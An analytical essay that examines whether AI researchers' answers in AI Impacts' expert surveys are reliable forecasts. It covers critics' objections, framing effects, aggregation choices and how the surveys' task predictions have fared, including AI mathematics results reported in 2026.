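# Are AI researchers reliable forecasters? The objection to AI Impacts' expert surveys

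## The surveys, the objection and the authors' defence

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring survey of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents estimate when machines will be able to perform particular tasks, when machines will be able to do all human work, and how that will turn out for humanity. The results are widely reported. In January 2024, for example, news outlets ran headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, a figure from the 2023 survey. Critics accept that the respondents know AI but doubt that knowing AI enables anyone to forecast it, and therefore doubt that governments should plan around the survey's dates and percentages.

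### Who answers, and what AI Impacts asks

The respondents had recently published papers at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts surveyed researchers from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and received answers from 352 and 738 people respectively. For 2023 it added three conferences and a journal, wrote to every author whose address it could find (about 20,000 people), and received answers from 2,778. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents were paid.

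The best-known dates come from two questions. One asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other asks about full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. For both, AI Impacts asks respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage. For HLMI, it also asks them to assume that science continues without major disruption. AI Impacts assigns questions at random to keep the survey short, so 1,714 people answered about HLMI in 2023 and 774 about FAOL.

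Nobody simply names a year. As Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), explain, each respondent supplies three pairs of a probability and a date. Half of them work in a fixed-years framing: they receive three horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and state the probability of reaching the milestone by each. The other half work in a fixed-probabilities framing: they receive 10%, 50% and 90%, and state how many years must pass before the milestone is that likely. The researchers then fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. This gives a function Fᵢ(t), the probability that respondent i assigns to the milestone arriving by year t. The aggregate forecast is the plain average of these curves:

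F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 0.5. The first three rounds gave these results.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, an early write-up of the 2022 survey, put the HLMI forecast at 2059, a year earlier than the later paper does. The difference does not affect the pattern. The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by 13 years in the fourteen months or so before the 2023 survey. In every round the FAOL date is more than sixty years later than the HLMI date, although the two definitions describe nearly the same thing.

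AI Impacts has also published its 2024 results, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". In October 2025 Grace said the results would be out soon, and they were on the project's website by November 2026.

In the 2023 survey, about 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Even so, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome (the survey's example was human extinction), and 38% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance.

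### The objection

The case against treating these figures as forecasts rests on three premises:

1. Knowing a field is one skill, and forecasting its future is another.
2. People learn calibration (matching their stated probabilities to how often things happen) from feedback, and questions about events decades away give them none.
3. Answers that move with the wording of a question do not express a settled estimate.

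If all three premises hold, respondents' expertise doesn't ensure that their forecasts are accurate, they have had no chance to become accurate through practice, and their answers show signs of inaccuracy. Few critics assert all three. Most rely on one or two, and it matters which, because the premises have different weaknesses and apply to different parts of the survey.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely on the premises about skill and feedback. On skill, they cite past research in which "domain experts perform worse than forecasting experts", who are trained to combine varied information and resist psychological biases. On feedback, they make a stronger claim than the premise requires. They argue that nobody could establish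 a forecaster's skill at predicting a risk such as human extinction, even in principle, because no past events resemble it closely enough, the outcome is decades away, and scores barely change when a forecaster exaggerates the probability of a rare event.

They support the last point with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event put to them, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, and the other does the same except that it never goes below 1%, so it reports a one-in-a-million danger as 1%, ten thousand times too high. Both are graded by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The second forecaster does worse only on the 1% of events whose true probability is under 1%, and the expected penalty on each of those is at most 0.01 squared, or one ten-thousandth.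 Averaged over all events, the penalty is less than one part in a million, while luck moves the score on any single event by about 0.3. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take on the order of a trillion forecasts. With the logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors more, it would still take about a hundred million.

This argument is strong against the extinction probabilities but weak against most of the survey. Nobody considers the arrival of HLMI by 2047 a one-in-a-million event, and AI Impacts also asks about 39 narrower tasks, many of which respondents expected AI to manage within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the difference. They write that forecasting AI milestones is "more achievable and meaningful" and that success at it would be evidence of skill, though they warn that milestones often have fuzzy definitions and are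 a poor guide to real-world effects. The lack of feedback is therefore most serious for the figures that make headlines and least serious for the short-range predictions, some of whose dates have already passed.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024), Dietterich doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and the article points out that nobody asks them to back up their predictions. This is another form of the premise about skill, since a quick answer to a questionnaire may not draw on what researchers know. Another critic, Émile Torres, remarked in BreezyScroll's *ai researchers suggest a 5 probability of human extinction* that such polls "don't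 have a good track record". The article mentions research from 2012 in which AI experts' long-term predictions were no more accurate than those of non-experts. That research predates every round of the ESPAI, so it bears on AI experts in general and doesn't show how accurate these respondents have been.

Dietterich also objected that some questions tell respondents to assume that someone will eventually build HLMI, which not every researcher accepts. This objection is fair for the question about "extremely bad" outcomes, which assumes that HLMI exists, but it doesn't apply to the separate questions about extinction. Those ask for the probability that "future AI advances" will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their medians in 2023 were 5% or 10%. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who answered the survey and regretted it, objected more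 directly to the wording. The questions specify neither the mechanism of a catastrophe nor the abilities of the AI involved, so respondents may be estimating the probability of quite different scenarios.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, makes the bluntest case for the wording premise in *AI Impacts Survey* (2024). Mowshowitz wrote that it makes "no sense" for machines to outdo humans at every task in 2047 but be unable to take over every occupation until 2116. Grace and colleagues say that they do not know what causes the gap, and that it would count as a framing effect insofar as the two terms refer to the same event.

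The 15% of researchers who replied in 2023 may differ from those who did not. AI Impacts' best evidence on this is that respondents who had hardly thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, 5%, as everyone else.

### The defence

Grace and colleagues concede much of this. They write in the introduction to the 2025 paper that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical forces that shape AI. Later they cite evidence that subject experts forecast poorly. They add that individual answers differ so widely that only a few can be near the truth, and that large framing effects count against the accuracy of even the averages. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Grace lists the survey's serious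 limitations, the first under a heading that calls experts' predictions "inconsistent and unreliable". But Grace and colleagues reject the conclusion that unreliable predictions are worthless, for four reasons.

Grace and colleagues first argue that AI researchers know the technology and have watched it develop, which they think places researchers among the people best able to make an informed guess. This requires only that researchers do better than whoever would otherwise be guessing. It could be tested by comparing researchers with other groups on questions that have since resolved. Narayanan and Kapoor expect trained forecasters to outperform researchers in such a test. They also suspect that researchers' forecasts lean in one direction, because a belief that AI can change the world is part of what draws people into the field.

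That suspicion also applies to the next reason, that an average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when the individual guesses are not. Averaging helps to the extent that respondents' errors are independent. Suppose each answer is the truth plus an error that all respondents share and an independent error specific to the individual. Averaging n answers reduces the typical size of the individual error by a factor of √n, or about 41 for the 1,714 people who answered about HLMI, but leaves the shared error unchanged. Narayanan and Kapoor, who mention the AI Impacts survey by name, see no reason why aggregation should help if most forecasters "share the same biases". Grace and colleagues say only that averages can be relatively accurate in other contexts, and that how informative these ones are remains an open question. The dispute is about how much of their error respondents share,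 which surveying more people cannot settle.

Grace's third reason, given in the AI Impacts FAQ, is that policy decisions are already "big bets on guesses about the future". A government that chooses between rushing a technology and regulating it is guessing at the size of the benefits and harms, even if it never states the guess. Trustworthy quantitative models would be better, but where there are none, she prefers the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people to the unstated guesses of a few officials.

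Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a legitimate state owes people reasons when it restricts their freedom, and that a number without a method behind it is not a reason. They conclude that policymakers should ignore aggregate survey figures and choose policies that help across a range of possible risk levels, including a negligible one. But policymakers who decline to use a probability are still guessing. As a reader commented on the essay, the uncertainty that undermines high estimates of the risk also undermines the pair's confident claim, near the end, that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Grace argues more convincingly that guessing is unavoidable, but her critics make a good case for limiting what a guess can justify.

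Lohn (2026) takes a position between them in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Lohn accepts that subjective expert judgment "may be the best evidence available" on catastrophic risk, but points out that analysts have other ways to express uncertainty and need not ask for probabilities. Grace also doesn't want anyone to act on the exact figures. She calls them rough estimates and thinks urgent, more dedicated analysis of the issues is often the better response. Dietterich, who declined to take the survey, similarly asks for funding for research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit.

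The remaining reason does not depend on forecasting skill. Grace writes that people have often assumed or asserted that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. If that were true, the public could take comfort from it. Thousands of researchers' answers show that it is false, even if every probability they gave is badly wrong.

### Evidence of opinion and evidence about the future

That last argument works because a survey can be evidence of what researchers believe without being good evidence of what will happen. For a survey to support a claim about belief, its sample has to resemble the field, and the respondents have to understand the questions and answer sincerely. A claim about the future also requires their beliefs to be a reliable guide to events. The premises about skill and feedback cast doubt only on this last requirement.

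Even the survey's margins of error measure uncertainty about the respondents' average opinion. The band around the HLMI forecast is narrower for 2023 than for 2022, but Grace and colleagues caution that this reflects a larger sample, which gives a better estimate of that average. Respondents did not agree with one another more than before, and the narrower band does not make it any more certain when HLMI will arrive.

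The premise about wording is a bigger problem for the defence, because it also casts doubt on the surveys as a measure of opinion. If a researcher would give one date when the question mentions tasks and a much later one when it mentions occupations, it is unclear which date the researcher believes. Mowshowitz proposes treating the HLMI answer as the field's view and using the FAOL answer only to compare years, because researchers are probably thinking more clearly about HLMI. That may be right, but nothing in the answers themselves shows that the earlier date is the more considered one. The claim that "AI researchers expect human-level machines by 2047" is therefore doubtful even as a report of opinion.

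The finding about concern is more robust. In 2023 AI Impacts asked each respondent two of four versions of a question about extinction or comparably bad outcomes. The median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. Mowshowitz observes that this difference looks larger than it is. Hardly anyone answers with a number between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of respondents say 10% or more. Mowshowitz thinks many of the survey's answers are incoherent, but still reads it as proof that existential risk is a mainstream concern within the field.

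It is harder to say how deep that concern goes. The extinction questions also cover severe and permanent disempowerment, and Grace acknowledges that "risk of extinction" may be a misleading summary if many respondents had something else in mind. In the same 2023 survey, 55% of those asked thought that people's worries about future AI risks stem largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that other investigators sorted the concerns stated by nearly 4,000 researchers and found that most were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios. These findings are compatible, because a person can put 5% on catastrophe when asked about it and still think more about other problems.

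Researchers' views on how fast AI should develop may also be shifting. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 39% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so the difference between their results does not measure a change in opinion.

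## How much the answers depend on the question

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent a version of a question, so every round of the ESPAI also tests how wording affects answers. If two large groups differ only in the version they received, and their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference.

### From three answers to one date

Some of what looks like a researcher's forecast is the work of the analysts. Each respondent gives three numbers and never sees the curve that the analysts fit to them. A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. Grace and colleagues therefore use the curve that minimizes the sum of squared differences between its probabilities and the stated ones. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that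 this occasionally misrepresents people badly. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives it 99.98%. Most fits are acceptable, though, and better-fitting curves hardly change the average.

The averaging matters more, because it can produce a 50% date that no respondent would give. Suppose one respondent gives HLMI an 80% chance of arriving by 2047 and another gives it 20%. The average is (0.8 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.5, so the aggregate forecast puts the 50% date at 2047. If asked for their own 50% dates, the first might say 2035 and the second 2080.

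The real answers about FAOL look much like this. Adamczewski plotted the probability of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 on each respondent's curve, and found large clusters near zero and near one, so the 50% date of 2116 falls between two groups. Opinions on HLMI are less polarised but still vary widely. When AI Impacts asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%.

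### Years or probabilities

The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings are two ways of asking for the same information. Someone who thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "50%" when asked how likely it is within 20 years, and "20 years" when asked when it will have a 50% chance of having arrived. In 2023, however, the aggregate forecast of the 837 people in the fixed-years group reached 50% in 34 years, while that of the 875 people in the fixed-probabilities group reached it in 17. The published date of 2047 combines a forecast of about 2057 with one of about 2040.

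The effect also appears in the raw answers, so it does not come from the curve-fitting. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the medians for the first round, and Adamczewski gives those for 2023.

| Median answer about HLMI | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 20 |
| Probability within 20 years | 10% | 30% |
| Probability within 40 years | 30% | 50% |

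In 2016, people asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of existing said in 40 years, while people asked how likely it was within 40 years said 30%. The second question was meant to say 50 years, but a typing error made it 40, which allows this direct comparison. AI Impacts kept the error in later rounds for consistency. In 2023 both groups expected HLMI sooner, but the mismatch was the same. Those asked for a date put the 50% point 20 years away, and those asked for a probability gave 30% within 20 years.

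AI Impacts found the same pattern when it put the questions to paid online workers, so the pattern isn't unique to AI researchers. AI Impacts describes the effect as consistent across most of the tasks and occupations in the survey. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, disagreed after checking ten of the 32 tasks. By Levermore's count, the fixed-years framing gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier for two. One of the five was composing a song good enough for the US Top 40. The fixed-probabilities group gave this a 50% chance within ten years, and the fixed-years group gave it 27.5%.

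Levermore counts transcribing speech among the later five, but by the published medians it belongs among the earlier ones, since the fixed-years group gave it 65% at ten years and the fixed-probabilities group gave it 50%. For 15 tasks, the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% point at exactly ten years. The fixed-years group's median for ten years was below 50% on seven of these, exactly 50% on five and above 50% on three. For nine other tasks, the fixed-probabilities group was 90% confident of success within ten years. The fixed-years group gave a lower probability at ten years on all nine, and only 40% to 70% on eight of them. Levermore is therefore right that the effect is not uniform, but the fixed-years group was usually more cautious, most consistently on the tasks that researchers expected soonest.

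### Tasks or occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger, with respondents in 2023 putting FAOL about 70 years later. Yet the two milestones look nearly equivalent, because an occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. In 2016 the median respondent even expected the single occupation of AI researcher to take longer to automate (50 years) than every human task (40 years).

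Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may be reacting to the words "task" and "occupation", which would make the gap a framing effect, or that they may not think of the two milestones as closely connected. The questions also differ in their instructions and placement. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume undisrupted science. The FAOL question, unlike the HLMI question, came at the end of a series in which respondents first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for that too.

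The instruction about science probably explains little of the gap. In the fixed-years group in 2023, the average probability of reaching the milestone within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. If one person held both of these beliefs, and they differed only because of the instruction, that person would have to think the chance of science avoiding major disruption over those 20 years was at most 12.3 / 34.7, or about 35%. It is hard to believe that AI researchers typically see at least a 65% chance of a major disruption to science in that time.

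The series of occupation questions is a better candidate. Full automation requires automating every job, and respondents had just been asked to think of one that would be automated very late. In 2016 the median 50% date for that job was 100 years away, and the median for FAOL, asked next, was 90 years. The answers to the two questions were also nearly identical at the 10% and 90% levels. Respondents may have carried the earlier answer over to the later question, but similar answers would also make sense if they sincerely thought that one job would take a century to automate. AI Impacts could separate these possibilities by asking some respondents about FAOL first. In its published rounds the occupation questions have always come first, so the 70-year gap measures the combined effect of changes in wording, instructions and order.

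Each person sees only one version, so these mismatches don't appear as contradictions in any individual's answers. In the 2023 survey, however, 206 participants did contradict themselves by giving probabilities that fell over time, although a milestone can't be less likely to have happened by 2073 than by 2043. Grace and colleagues dropped these 555 answers, out of 17,793 questions put to 2,752 people. They dropped another 117 in which the three probabilities added up to 100%, from people who had made the first mistake elsewhere and seemed to be dividing a single probability among three dates. These errors affect about 4% of the questions, too few to account for the differences between framings, which remain after the errors are removed.

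### Extinction and the rare-events experiment

The answers about extinction look more stable at first. In 2023 AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three wordings of the extinction question:

1. the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment caused by "future AI advances";
2. the probability of the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems";
3. the first wording with a limit of 100 years.

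The medians were 5%, 10% and 5%. The second figure should not exceed the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such a catastrophe. But the underlying difference is small, as Mowshowitz observed. For the first wording, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with 51% for the second, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The share should be lower for the version with a time limit, and it was, at 41%.

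All three versions ask for a percentage, however, and a different kind of question may produce very different answers. Karger and colleagues (2023), who ran a forecasting tournament on existential risk, also surveyed 912 college graduates. Asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. In a follow-up, the team first showed them the odds of various events, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. If AI researchers responded in the same way, their 5% figure would be an artefact of being asked for a percentage.

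Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that this is unlikely. Her first argument is that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5%. But the experiment's results count against this argument, because the graduates' median for extinction from any cause was exactly 5% when they answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. They may not have been rounding at all. Someone who thinks of extinction as "very unlikely but possible" has to turn that phrase into a number, and 5% sounds like a very low probability on a scale from 0 to 100.

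She also argues that if 5% really means less than 1%, it is unclear what the many people who answered 10% or 50% meant. This is a better argument, but it supports the upper half of the distribution more than it supports the median. On the first wording, 53% of respondents gave less than 10%. If all of them meant less than 1%, the median would be below 1% even if everyone else meant what they wrote. The finding that nearly half of researchers put the risk at 10% or more would still hold.

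Grace's third argument is that people who have thought a lot about the subject have probably come across other rare events, so their estimates should be lower if the effect is real and lasting. Instead, respondents who reported having thought at length about how smarter-than-human machines would affect society gave higher estimates, with a median of 9% on the extinction questions, against 5% for those who had hardly considered it. Grace and colleagues admit that this may be because worried people think about the subject more. The difference also disappears on the separate question about how HLMI will turn out, where both groups gave "extremely bad" outcomes a median of 5%. Still, there is no sign that thinking more about the subject moves people's estimates towards one in a million.

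Finally, she notes that the effect has been seen only once, to her knowledge, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable. This is a fair point, because very small examples can pull answers down, just as a percentage scale can keep them high. One example was the chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States, given as 1 in 10 million, and the graduates rated extinction from AI a third as likely. Karger and colleagues also changed both the examples and the answer format, so their result doesn't show which change mattered.

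The effect is probably smaller on AI researchers than on the public, because researchers are used to working with numbers and many had views on the subject before the survey. But even a much smaller effect, such as a reduction by a factor of 100, would turn 5% into 0.05%. Until someone asks a random half of an ESPAI sample the "1 in X" question, the agreement between the three wordings shows only that the median is stable among questions that ask for a percentage.

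### How far the analysis moves the dates

Analysts' choices can also change a forecast. In December 2024, AI Impacts published Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data. AI Impacts' short announcement, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, introduced the reanalysis and open-source code that lets anyone repeat the calculations with different settings. The table compares the original method, as Adamczewski reproduced it, with the version Adamczewski prefers.

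| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 2110 for FAOL differs slightly from the 2116 in the published paper.)

Using the median instead of the mean changes the spread of the forecast much more than its centre. For an early year, most respondents give a probability near zero but a few give a high one, which pulls the mean above the median. For a distant year, a minority of doubters pulls the mean below the median. The median curve therefore starts rising later and finishes sooner. But when Adamczewski kept the two questions separate, the 50% dates were very close to the published ones. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice.

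Some specialists recommend a third method, averaging the odds geometrically, which gives extreme answers more weight. The ordinary mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and replacing the 1% with 0.1% only lowers it to 5.05%. With the geometric mean of the odds, the same change lowers the result from 3.2% to 1.0%. But the method fails on the ESPAI data because in almost any year some of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and a single such curve can fix the whole average at that value.

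The date of 2073 comes almost entirely from pooling the two questions with equal weight. Adamczewski pools them because readers will remember one number whatever is published, and they currently choose the earlier one. Of 20 papers citing the survey, seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, and six of those gave only HLMI. The worry about selective quotation is justified, but the pooled date, like the average of the two invented respondents, falls in a gap between groups who gave very different answers. Pooling also assumes that both questions are equally good measures of the same belief. If the series of occupation questions distorts the FAOL answers, the pooled date includes half of that distortion. Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already pools the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, and anyone who objects to pooling on principle would have to separate those too.

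Adamczewski's other recommendation, which is easier to accept, is to report two points on the curve and the range of opinion instead of a single year. In the pooled data, the median respondent gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048, but a quarter of respondents give it less than 1% and another quarter give it more than 60%.

### What framing effects can prove

Question wording affects comparisons between rounds much less, because AI Impacts asked the same questions in the same framings each time. Within the fixed-probabilities group alone, the typical 50% date for HLMI moved about 12 years closer between 2022 and 2023 (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 17 years), a change that the wording doesn't explain.

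The dates themselves are much less certain. Suppose the evidence available in 2023 supported some best estimate of when HLMI would become as likely as not. One group of researchers put that point 17 years away and the other put it 34 years away, so at least one group missed the best estimate by eight and a half years or more. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the forecast for at least one of them was off by more than 30 years. The survey therefore doesn't support a plan that depends on HLMI arriving in 2047 rather than in 2040 or 2057.

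But the best estimate need not lie between the two answers. It could have been 8 years, which is earlier than both groups predicted, or 60, which is later than both. Framing effects therefore don't support critics who cite them as a reason to expect AI later than the surveys suggest, or anyone who cites them as a reason to expect it sooner.

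## How the surveys' predictions have turned out

The wording experiments show that researchers' answers change with how a question is phrased, but only outcomes can show whether researchers expect AI too early or too late. So far, outcomes are known only for the survey's narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or winning at poker.

### Scoring the 2016 tasks

Levermore (2023) graded the 2016 forecasts for 32 tasks, using the median answers of the fixed-probabilities group. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in under a year. Levermore therefore treated whatever AI had publicly achieved by February 2023 as feasible by February 2022, five and a half years after the survey. Ten of the tasks were feasible by then, compared with about nine expected from the researchers' probabilities.

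The Brier score measures errors on individual tasks, which can cancel out in a total. Levermore puts the researchers' forecast at 90% that AI would by then play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. It did, so the penalty is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. The forecast for writing simple algorithms in Python was 10%. AI could do that too, so the penalty is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The Brier score for the pair is the average, 0.41. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

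Over all 32 tasks the researchers scored 0.21. A copy of Levermore's post on the AI Impacts blog still has the original figure of 0.19. Two days after publishing, Levermore changed two verdicts, deciding that AI had not beaten the best players of the video game Starcraft but could explain its moves in computer games. Recalculating the score from the published forecasts and verdicts gives 0.2125, or 0.1875 with the two changes undone.

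Levermore also checked whether the researchers tended to predict dates that were too early or too late. They would have scored 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that belief in AI's importance biases researchers' forecasts, at least for these tasks over these years.

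But the score depends heavily on a few judgements. Levermore judged that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would get high grades, while others thought ChatGPT already could. Reversing that one judgement raises the score to 0.24, barely better than saying 50% every time. Levermore's 90% confidence interval for the number of tasks met was 7 to 15. There are also few confident forecasts to check, with seven tasks at the 50% level and one at 90%.

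Rounding is a smaller problem. Levermore rounded each probability down to the last one stated, so a task with a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten counted as 10% anywhere in between. The score would be about 0.20 with the rough in-between probabilities Levermore used to estimate the expected total. But rounding makes the comparison with earlier and later dates cruder than it looks, because a small shift in the date can drop a task from 50% to 10%.

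Whether the researchers knew which tasks would come first is less clear. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that they had some idea. But that was a single shuffle, and a forecaster who gave every task the same 31% chance would have scored 0.215, almost exactly what the researchers did. Nobody in 2016 could have known that 31% was the right figure, so the researchers deserve credit for predicting the overall pace. They did less well at predicting progress in particular areas. Levermore found that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the researchers expected, and robotics and game playing more slowly.

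### The same questions in 2022

The 2022 survey makes the 2016 result look partly lucky. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Alexander compared both surveys' forecasts with events up to 2023. The 2016 median forecasts were too early about as often as they were too late. In 2022 AI Impacts asked a mostly new group of researchers about the same 32 tasks. By Alexander's count, AI had achieved nine of them by 2023, all earlier than the median forecast and eight before the date by which respondents had given it even a 10% chance.

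AI could already do some of these tasks when the survey went out. The AI Pluribus had beaten leading poker players in 2019, yet the 2022 respondents predicted that AI would manage the poker task in 2027. They may have assumed that a question about the future could not be about something that had already happened. Alexander therefore looked at five tasks that AI first managed with ChatGPT, about three months after the survey closed. The median forecasts had put those tasks between four and ten years away.

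Alexander suggests that respondents choose a waiting time that sounds right for the difficulty of the task, and give much the same answer whenever they are asked. A researcher who always says that AI is "about seven years" from writing a school essay is right in 2016 but badly wrong in 2022. If respondents had always answered this way, the predicted dates would have moved six years later between the surveys, whereas fixed predictions would not have moved at all. The median shift was three years later. Grace and colleagues report something similar over a longer period. Of the 18 tasks they compare with 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys, despite AI's progress in the meantime.

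Alexander's verdicts are as subjective as Levermore's. Alexander's table for the 2016 survey counts two tasks as met, transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video, that the table for the 2022 survey does not. Still, even if a few verdicts were reversed, the forecasts would be wrong by years about tasks that AI achieved within months.

### Ten years after the first survey

The fixed-years group's ten-year forecasts from 2016 came due in mid-2026, but no one seems to have published scores for them. The table compares five of them with what has happened since, only as an illustration. The probabilities are the medians AI Impacts published, and the years for the first three tasks are from Alexander.

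| Task | Chance within 10 years, as given in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 70% | Yes, 2019 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert with web access | 50% | Yes, 2022 |
| Write a history essay that earns high grades | 25% | Yes, 2023 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, without help | 5% | Arguably, 2026 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 55% | Not by early 2023 |

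Five tasks are too few to show calibration, and successes are easier to confirm than failures, so the totals are more informative. Added together, the group's 32 medians imply that AI would meet about 13 tasks by mid-2026. By Levermore's count, it had met 10 by February 2023, or 11 with the essay, so two or three more in the following three years would have met the forecast. The fixed-probabilities group was more optimistic, with answers that imply about 18. Whether researchers as a whole predicted progress that was too slow or too fast over the decade depends partly on which question framing is scored.

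### Mathematics in 2026

The 2023 survey added harder tasks, and the forecast dates for most of them have not arrived. One task is to take a list of long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems (seven problems, each with a $1 million prize), and "solve one without more input from humans". Respondents expected AI to do this, or to prove publishable theorems, about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel. Grace and colleagues' chart of the forecasts places solving an open problem after HLMI, which respondents expected in 2047.

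AI reached this level of mathematics much sooner. Its results were still modest in November 2025. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a team that tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and slightly improved the best known solutions to 23. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that in September 2026 an internal OpenAI model settled the Millennium problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Only one of the seven Millennium problems had been solved before then.

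On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the next day.

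The Riemann proof does not meet the survey's condition about human input. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude supplied a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The Navier-Stokes proof is a better candidate if OpenAI's staff did little more than set the problem. There were rumours before the announcement about where that proof came from, and OpenAI denied them. But the survey requires only that a leading lab could build such a system within a year. Models already contribute so much that a strict reading probably delays the date by a year or two at most, whereas the forecast was for more than two decades.

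The theorems task is harder to judge, because the AI must work "routinely and autonomously" and choose its own theorems. An Anthropic staff member told a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros behave as the hypothesis requires, up from the previous record of 41.6%. This was a significant theorem that nobody had asked for, though one case doesn't show that Claude can produce them routinely. What counts as "publishable" is also open to dispute. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) notes that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran past 250,000 pages.

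No similar event settles when AI could write a bestseller, since the task only requires a novel good enough for the list, whether or not it gets there. The predicted order was still wrong. For the 20-year gap to hold, AI would have had to become capable of writing a bestseller in about 2006.

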